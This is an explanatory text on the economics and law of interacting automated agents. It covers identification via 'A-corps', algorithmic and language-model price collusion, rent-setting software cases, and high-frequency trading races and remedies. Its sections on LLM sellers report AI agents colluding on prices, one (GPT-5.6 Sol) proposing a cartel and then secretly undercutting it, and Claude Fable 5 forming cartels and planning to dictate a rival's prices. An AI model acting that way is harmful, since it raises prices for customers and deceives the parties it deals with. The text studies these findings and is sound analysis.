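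Identifying agents involves two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first, called thin identification, connects an action to the people behind the agent, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Owners have reason to make this difficult, because an untraceable agent exposes them to no lawsuits, and starting another copy of an agent is far easier than stealing a human identity. The second, thick identification, means working out which agents form a lasting unit with the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm.

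Thin identification would be enough if owners could always prevent the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare cases where owners cannot prevent it to a murder by an employee that no manager ordered or could have foreseen. Punishing only the employer would do little to prevent the next murder. They argue that an agent, conscious or not, has goals that a penalty can obstruct.

One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act needs a digital certificate, which the owner first gives to a managing agent. The manager can then grant limited powers to other agents. All agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the manager has reason to delegate only to agents that share its goals and won't waste the company's assets on lawsuits. Companies with careless managers should run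 out of money. Over time, each surviving company should act as a single unit that responds to the threat of damages, however often its agents copy themselves, split or merge.

This seems most convincing for contracts, because the other party can ask for the certificate before agreeing. A person who receives spam or loses river water has no such chance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect voluntary adoption to fall short and want legal mandates, imposed where agents need access to things such as computing power or the American market. Email providers could do the same by rejecting automated messages without a certificate.

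The threat of damages also deters a company only if it has something to lose. An owner could place each risky task in a separate A-corp with assets of 1,000, and the court would identify the right company but find that it had too little to pay the damages. The owner would still be responsible for harm that reasonable care could have prevented, but not for the rest. A registry of A-corps would therefore have to require insurance or minimum assets that increase with how much damage the agents could do, much as most countries require drivers to insure their cars.

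## Pricing programs and agreements that harm customers

If agents can easily make binding contracts, sellers can use them to agree on higher prices. Two shops could agree to stop competing through the same kind of contract that the ten firms on the river could use to stop harming one another. The shops' customers would have no say in the contract and would pay the higher prices, so in such cases cooperation between automated firms causes the harm.

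### What two sellers gain and their customers lose

Suppose two automated shops sell similar drinks, which cost them 2 each. A shop that charges p while its rival charges r sells

14 − 2p + r

drinks a day. If the shops set their prices separately, both charge 6, because at that price neither can gain by changing only its own. If they choose one price to maximise their combined profit, they charge 8.

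| | Separate prices | Joint price | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Drinks sold by both shops | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Combined profit | 64 | 72 | +8 |
| Customers' benefit beyond what they pay | 64 | 36 | −28 |
| Total for everyone | 128 | 108 | −20 |

Customers pay 2 more for each of the 12 drinks they still buy. The extra 24 is a transfer to the shops, a pecuniary effect. The deadweight loss of 20 comes from the four drinks the shops no longer sell, which were worth an average of 7 each to customers and cost 2 each to supply.

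Customers would lose 28 from the deal and the shops would gain only 8, so customers could in principle pay the shops to keep competing. But there are many customers, and each would rather let the others pay. More generally, a group that bargains without some of the people affected can gain at their expense, even if they lose more than the group gains.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

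The shops also have a reason to cheat. Each earns 36 if both charge 8, and 32 if both charge 6. If one charges 6 while the other stays at 8, the cheaper shop earns 40 and the other earns 24. If they set prices only once and could choose only 6 or 8, charging 6 would be the dominant strategy.

The choice changes when the shops compete every day. Suppose each shop charges 8 until one of them cuts its price, after which both charge 6 forever. A shop that cuts its price gains 4 on the first day and loses 4 on every later day. The cut is unprofitable if the shop gives each day's profit more than half the weight of the previous day's. If the rival takes two days to notice, the weight must be more than 71 percent of the previous day's. Programs can check prices every few minutes, and profit a few minutes from now is worth almost as much as profit now. Automation therefore makes the high price easier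 to sustain, even if the shops never exchange messages.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn such behaviour without being told to cooperate and without communicating. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much profit each price will bring, given the latest prices, and improves its estimates by trial and error. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price too, a punishment that made the first cut unprofitable, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few rounds.

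Hadfield and Koh describe a different explanation for the high prices, from Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggest that the programs try too few alternatives and that forcing them to explore more brings prices closer to the competitive level. Another group found that trading programs can learn from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trades permanently. If these explanations are right, high prices are partly a shared mistake that a rival with a better program could exploit. Better programs might then bring prices down, whereas improving a program that has learned to punish price cuts would probably make it better at punishing them.

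Programs can also raise prices without benefiting anyone. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) recounts a 2011 case in which two Amazon booksellers priced a book about flies with automatic rules. The first seller's rule set its price at 0.9963 times the second's, and the second seller's rule set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together the rules raised the price by about 27 percent a day, until the book cost $23,698,655.93. A very high price therefore does not by itself show that programs are colluding.

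### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, which limits their use in real markets. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), this is why Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models, which can start work from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. One version of the instructions added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but lower with the added reminder. The agents wrote plans for their own later use, and concerns about price wars in these plans helped to explain the high prices.

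*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents would still collude if the sellers differed. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but was not told how demand worked. In control runs, the agents came within 5 percent of both a monopolist's most profitable price and the single-round competitive price. Two agents told to care only about immediate profit also priced competitively. The agents could therefore find the competitive price, and those told to care about later profit moved away from it.

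| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
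| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the two-shop example, a 22 percent increase would raise the price to 7.32. The shops would gain about 7 a day and their customers would lose about 19.

Differences between sellers usually helped customers, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led with a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller didn't help either, although the agents took longer to settle on a price. With automated firms, the worrying case is a market where a few sellers use similar models, have the same data and pursue long-run profit, which is what many owners would choose anyway.

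GPT-5-mini behaved much like DeepSeek-R1, and it responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such an instruction is easy to give, but the owner has to want to give it. In the example, two shops whose agents obeyed it would each earn 32 a day instead of 36.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered earlier rounds. The firms came to specialise in different products without sending each other messages. The paper also describes a newer finding that a platform and its sellers can separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Delegating the search for a low price may therefore not protect customers from collusion.

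Agents that can communicate sometimes propose a cartel. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were. All of them bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

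Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol quickly broke the agreement, which suggests that such cartels are fragile. But even after Sol cheated, its price was 43 percent above what it paid, so customers gained little. Only a comparison with runs in which the same models could not email one another would show how much the agreements raised prices.

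Newer models have not consistently colluded less. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena in February 2026. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8's successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer to dictate the competitor's prices.

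### Petrol stations and apartments

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly they changed their prices. Stations without nearby competitors did not earn higher margins after adopting it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted. In a 2020 version of the study, that increase was 28 percent and began about a year after adoption, consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

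Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no competitor and stations whose only competitor had not adopted the software. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations used the software and could not observe what the programs had learned.

Rent-setting software is a more disputed case because competing landlords use the same supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, recommends rents for apartments across the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected private data from landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to their competitors. The statement also alleges that rules in the software called "guardrails" overrode its ordinary calculations in ways that tended to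 push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing at meetings for users. In the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, landlords allegedly used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments, according to WSOC-TV.

Arizona estimates in a lawsuit that landlords follow RealPage's rent recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, partly because those who deviate too often risk losing access to the software (Open Markets Institute, *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*). RealPage's lawyer says there has been a great deal of misinformation about the software and that the private data were aggregated and anonymised (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

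A high acceptance rate doesn't settle the dispute, since landlords would also accept recommendations that were just good forecasts. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence for both explanations. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms but also cut them more in slumps, as better forecasting would predict. Rents were also higher where more landlords used the software, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 per apartment a month. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for all affected renters in 2023. The gap shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions about the rents landlords would have set independently.

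### What the law forbids in late 2026

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but charging the same high price as a competitor is not illegal in itself. An agreement made by email, as in the Arena, is the easiest to prove, though a court would still have to decide whether the owners are liable for what their agents agreed to. Where competitors share a supplier, plaintiffs can argue that the supplier is the hub of a conspiracy and its customers the spokes. The University of Florida's discussion of rent software compares the software to an old case in which cinemas followed a film distributor's letter without contacting one another.

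A court approved a settlement of the federal case against RealPage in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. With narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, so that the software can't make rents easier to raise than to cut. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

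Several states maintain that the federal deal with RealPage does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a suit by renters against RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

California has a broader law, in force since January 2026. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 16729* (2025) prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. The term covers any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price, including public data, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. But legislators dropped a plan to ban algorithms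 that use competitors' private data, so a plaintiff still has to show conspiracy or coercion.

California also made such lawsuits easier to start. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). California's new law does not require this, which helps plaintiffs who cannot see a company's software until a court orders the company to disclose it.

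New York tried to avoid the problem of proving an agreement. Its law, which took effect in December 2025, was the first statewide ban on rent-setting algorithms, according to Multifamily Dive. One provision barred landlords from setting rents by following software that performs a "coordinating function". On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. The judge held that the recommendations are commercial speech, even though software produces them, and called the decision a "close call" (Devlin 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). New York asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. If the reasoning stands, it could limit laws on many other kinds of pricing software.

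Cities and counties have gone further. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists fourteen local laws, one of which takes effect in January 2027. San Francisco allows penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and each month of use for each apartment may count as a separate violation. A landlord that used prohibited software for 200 apartments for a year could owe up to $2.4 million. Tenants there have to show that the landlord used software that relied on competitors' private data, which is probably easier than proving a conspiracy.

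None of these rules clearly covers two landlords whose separate agents read each other's advertised rents and learn not to undercut. The agents exchange no messages, share no private data and have no common supplier. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal because of how they respond to rivals. Courts can't inspect a manager's thoughts, but an investigator could test a program by showing it a rival's price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, and seeing whether it punishes the cut and then returns to the high price. This test is hard to apply because an honest competitor also cuts its price when a rival does. Keppo and colleagues would judge by whether prices stay above the competitive level, but in a real market nobody knows that level exactly.

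### Why a corrective tax fits badly

A corrective tax reduces an activity that firms do too much of. The two shops sell too little, so a tax on each drink would reduce sales further, as it did for the monopolist in Buchanan's objection. If the shops set their price jointly and pay a tax of 2 per drink, they raise the price from 8 to 9 and sell 10 drinks instead of 12. A subsidy of 4 per drink would bring the price back to 6, but it would cost the government 64 a day and raise the shops' combined profit from 72 to 128. A tax on profit would leave the price at 8, as it left automation unchanged in the layoff model.

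A government could instead tax only the part of the price above 6, but it would have to know that 6 is the competitive price, which changes whenever costs or demand change. The law therefore prohibits price-fixing altogether. A complete ban suits this harm better than it suits the river, where it would have destroyed the value of the first 60 units, because no amount of fixing the price of drinks is useful. Sharing data can be useful, for example when it helps a landlord fill empty apartments, so the rules on software restrict particular kinds of data and leave forecasting legal.

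Damages provide the incentive to obey the ban. American federal law lets customers who win an antitrust case recover three times the overcharge. Each shop in the example gains 4 from a day of collusion but overcharges its customers by 12, so it would owe them 36. Collusion is therefore unprofitable if the chance of having to pay damages is above one in nine. The $360 million in the renters' settlements is less than a tenth of the White House estimate of harm for 2023 alone, though that estimate is disputed and settlements also reflect the chance that the plaintiffs would have lost.

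Competition authorities also offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses, which gives the members a reason to distrust each other. This works only when a member knows the cartel exists. An owner whose agent has learned to match a rival's high price may see only good profits. If no court would find an agreement, the expected damages are also zero, whatever multiple of the harm the law lets courts award.

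## Trading programs and changes to market rules

Programs that react to one another can cause harm without any agreement that a court could punish. Financial markets have had this problem for decades because their trading programs act for competing owners who never meet. Exchanges also have a remedy besides taxes, quotas and property rights. They can change the rules under which programs trade so that a harmful act is no longer profitable, without putting a price on each act.

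### How the speed race works

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell the same thing, such as a share. It earns the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Suppose a market maker in London offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00, and news then raises their price in another market to £10.10. Until the market maker cancels its offer, the first trader to accept it gains £100.

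Suppose ten equally fast firms see the news at the same moment. One of them, the market maker, tries to cancel its offer, and the other nine try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so chance determines whose message comes first. The market maker escapes one time in ten and loses £90 on average, while each of the others gains £10 on average. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage.

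The market maker could expect to make £10 from each such price jump by sniping instead. It will therefore post offers only if ordinary trades bring in £100 per jump, £90 to cover its losses and £10 to match the profit from sniping. If investors make 50 ordinary trades between jumps, they pay £2 on each trade through a wider spread. Having more firms compete doesn't reduce this, because the market maker's losses and the profit from sniping still add up to £100.

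So far the £100 is a transfer from investors to trading firms. The waste comes from the firms' spending to compete for it. Suppose a faster connection costs £5 per price jump. A firm that buys one alone wins nearly every race and nets about £95. If all ten buy one, each nets £5, and a firm that refused would win nothing. Each firm therefore does better by buying, whatever the others do, yet when all have bought, each has the same chance of winning as before. The firms can repeat this with ever faster equipment until they have spent the whole £100.

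Budish, Cramton and Shim (*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, 2015) blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. They studied a fund and a futures contract that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and so should move together. The typical chance to profit from a gap between their prices shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per chance hardly changed. One company had spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13.

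### What the races cost

Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade, so for years nobody could count the races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in 2015 and including failed attempts. It counted a race when at least two traders tried to buy, sell or cancel orders for the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

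Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later.

An investor who traded £10,000 of shares outside a race paid about 53p because of the races. The total cost of trading, measured by the spread investors actually paid, was a little over £3, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17 percent. They estimate the sums at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

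The $5 billion is the prize in the races, not the deadweight loss. What the winners keep after paying for speed is a transfer. The loss is what all the firms spend on speed, plus the value of trades that investors give up because of wider spreads. The London data measure neither. The worldwide figure also assumes that other markets resemble London in 2015. According to the researchers, households need not worry about the races when planning their savings, but large investors have reason to.

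### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The speed race costs a little every minute, while the flash crash of May 6, 2010 was a rare and much larger failure, in which American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined every trade in E-mini futures, the market where the fall began. These are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500.

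At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Other traders' programs then responded.

| Trader | What it did | Why this suited its owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual fund company | Sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price | Protected a share portfolio without dominating the market |
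| 16 fastest trading accounts | Bought at first, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts | Earned little per contract, so avoided large holdings |
| Slower market makers | Bought a little and held it, while some stopped trading | Avoided a loss they couldn't absorb |
| Arbitrageurs | Bought futures and sold the matching shares | Profited from the gap between the two prices |
| Small investors | Had standing orders to sell shares if the price fell | Limited their losses |

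The fastest traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Their limits were sensible, but the two groups combined could absorb less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The arbitrageurs took on more contracts and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The fund's selling rule made matters worse because it tied sales to trading volume, which can rise without any new buyers. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but in this case the fastest traders were passing contracts among themselves. According to the official findings, they traded over 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. If such trading raises volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of volume sells 3,600 a minute instead of 1,800.

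By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level that morning. The exchange's safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

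Researchers still disagree about the cause. Chiodo and Müller partly blame a trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. The data company Nanex argued that the fund only posted offers for others to accept and never accepted buyers' existing bids. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. They think the link between futures and shares may have broken down, so that arbitrageurs could not bring in buyers from the stock market.

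Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fastest traders changed their behaviour during the fall. The second-by-second relationship between these traders' holdings and the price was much the same as on the three days before, whereas the relationship for slower market makers changed. This is evidence against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned. They could still have deepened the fall, because selling just ahead of a price drop may be harmless on a calm day but damaging when hardly any buyers are left.

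### Four rules compared

The London figures give a common scale for comparing rules meant to curb the speed race. Trading firms there earned about £0.42 from races per £10,000 of total trading. Races made up only 22 percent of that trading, so the average profit was about £1.90 per £10,000 traded in races, or 0.019 percent.

| Rule | Saving per £10,000 of ordinary trading | Cost to the investor | Effect in a crash |
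| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction tax of £1.90 per £10,000 | Up to 53p | £1.90 | Little |
| Fee of 25p per message | Little | Wider spreads | Little |
| Trading halt | None | None on a normal day | Gives buyers time to arrive |
| Auction every tenth of a second | About 53p | A wait of a twentieth of a second on average | Possibly a little |

A transaction tax of £1.90 would make the average race unprofitable, but investors would pay it too, and it would cost them more than three times as much as the races do. The government could return the money, but the value of the trades that the tax prevented would still be lost. In the flash crash, such a tax would have cost the mutual fund company less than $800,000 on a sale of $4.1 billion, which would hardly have deterred it.

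Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986, to 2 percent for a purchase and sale together. Steven Umlauf found in 1993 that, after the increase, 60 percent of trading in the most active Swedish shares moved to London and prices became no steadier. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. France introduced a tax of 0.2 percent on purchases of large companies' shares in 2012. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that trading fell and the market worked no better. The French tax applies only to shares a buyer still owns at the end of the day, so programs that buy and sell within seconds do not pay it.

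Britain charges a 0.5 percent tax on share purchases, about 26 times the tax that would end an average race. Races presumably persist in London because firms that qualify as intermediaries are exempt. Without an exemption, market makers would have to widen their spreads. But the exemption is hard to confine to market making because the same firms also snipe. The six leading firms in the London data posted 42 percent of the offers that others accepted in races.

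A fee on messages charges losers as well as winners. In a race worth £2 between equally fast firms, a fee of 25p makes it unprofitable for more than eight to take part, but one of the firms still gets the stale offer. A market maker that revises its prices 10,000 times a day would pay £2,500 a day. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that fast traders sent fewer messages and spreads widened after Canada's regulator began to charge by the message in 2012.

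A limit on messages works better against a malfunctioning program. Chiodo and Müller describe how Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its system didn't record completed orders and kept placing them again. An automatic limit on orders could have stopped this early. The firm bore most of the loss itself, so it had a reason to want such a limit, unlike a firm that profits from sniping.

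### Stopping trade for a while

A trading halt removes the advantage of selling first. It was better suited to the flash crash than a tax because the harm from selling another contract changed so quickly. A sale of 1,000 contracts mattered little in the morning, but at 2:45 p.m. it could have filled nearly all the remaining buy orders. A corrective tax would have had to rise many times over within minutes, whereas the exchange only had to detect that the price was about to fall too far.

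The recovery after the five-second pause is encouraging, but it is one case, and prices might have turned anyway. Halts can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when a main share index moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. Shareholders who expect to be locked in when the index has moved 7 percent have good reason to sell when it has moved 5 percent. On January 7 the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading.

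Halting trading in individual shares can disrupt the arbitrage that links markets. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. When some of a fund's shares are halted, nobody can be sure what the fund is worth, so arbitrageurs are less willing to buy it when it looks cheap.

### Auctions at short intervals

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all matching orders at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than the market maker then gains from its speed only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Even then, several snipers usually see the same news and have to compete on price. If one bids £10.05 for the stale shares, another will bid £10.06, and so on until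 the price approaches £10.10. The market maker therefore loses almost nothing, and firms have little reason to pay for faster cables.

The best evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which made the opposite change on March 23, 2020, replacing auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with Korean ones to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, which was disrupting both markets. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to better-timed orders. Their other costs and profits shrank, but by less, so trading became more expensive overall. In the least traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. Measures of price accuracy gave mixed results.

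Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with an interest in the answer, argues in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that the same switch was a success for continuous trading. It reports lower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer at the quoted prices. Larger offers help someone with a lot to sell, but they don't show what investors paid once they traded. The comparison with Korea is more convincing evidence of that. Neither study tests the actual proposal, since Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart rather than a tenth of a second. In laboratory experiments, Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas also found lower trading costs with frequent auctions.

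Exchanges may have little incentive to offer auctions, even if auctions save investors money. They earn fees on volume, and in Taiwan volume rose under continuous trading. An exchange in London that ended the races could lose up to a fifth of its business. Investors might prefer an exchange with auctions, but each wants to trade where the others already are. In 2021 the American exchange company Cboe obtained permission for auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, and it planned to keep continuous trading there as well. A regulator could require all exchanges to switch together, which would remove the risk of being first.

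In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear sniping offer to trade larger quantities. This is plausible for a brief gap in orders, but auctions would probably not have prevented the crash of May 2010, which lasted long enough for about 8,000 of them. The fund wanted to sell far more than the market makers would hold, regardless of how the exchange matched orders.

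### AI models as traders

Language models respond too slowly to win races measured in millionths of a second. They are more likely to decide what to buy and leave the timing to faster programs, so slowing the race would do little to prevent their mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had models trade in a simulated stock market. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, even at a loss, and Lopez-Lira warns that models that respond alike to similar instructions could destabilise a market.

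A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it helps only if someone reaches a different conclusion during the pause. If most traders use copies of one model, they may all still want to sell when trading resumes, much as the agents in the road experiment stayed on the crowded road round after round.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that trading programs that learn by trial and error can collude much as pricing programs do. They do so by punishing rivals when prices are fairly predictable, and through a shared bias against aggressive trading when prices are noisy. Auctions that remove the reward for being first may not prevent either kind of collusion, because neither depends on speed.

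### Beyond financial markets

Other settings where automated firms interact could also collect requests before acting on them. Suppose a clinic releases 20 appointments at 9 a.m. and gives them to whoever asks first. Agents will compete on speed, and patients without an agent will get nothing. If the clinic collects requests for an hour and then chooses by medical need, or by lottery, a faster agent has no advantage. Patients wait an hour to learn the result, which hardly matters for an appointment next week.

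Rules can also keep programs from acting all at once. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies whose programs all select 2 a.m. as the best time to switch on their customers' devices. If a million 7-kilowatt car chargers start together, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of several large power stations. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. Spread over ten minutes, the same increase is about 12 megawatts a second. The delay barely inconveniences drivers, and companies don't need to know each other's plans for it to work.

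These rules work because the programs have to trade through an exchange, whose operator knows which firms send orders, records every message and can disconnect a firm that breaks the rules. Most automated firms, by contrast, deal with one another in many places, often without knowing that the other side is a program. Chiodo and Müller propose public registers of automated systems and licences for the companies that run them, partly to reduce the number of systems that can interact. Reducing the number from 100 to 50 would cut the possible pairs from 4,950 to 1,225. But a register would only list the systems and would not record how they interact, as an exchange does.

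A platform's owner may also profit from the activity that a better rule would reduce, as exchanges profit from volume. Rules about how firms interact in a market mainly protect the people who take part in it. Auctions, for example, lower costs for investors because investors trade on the exchange. If ten firms bought their river water in the fairest possible auction, residents downstream would still bear a cost of 4 per unit, unless the rules also limited how much water was for sale.
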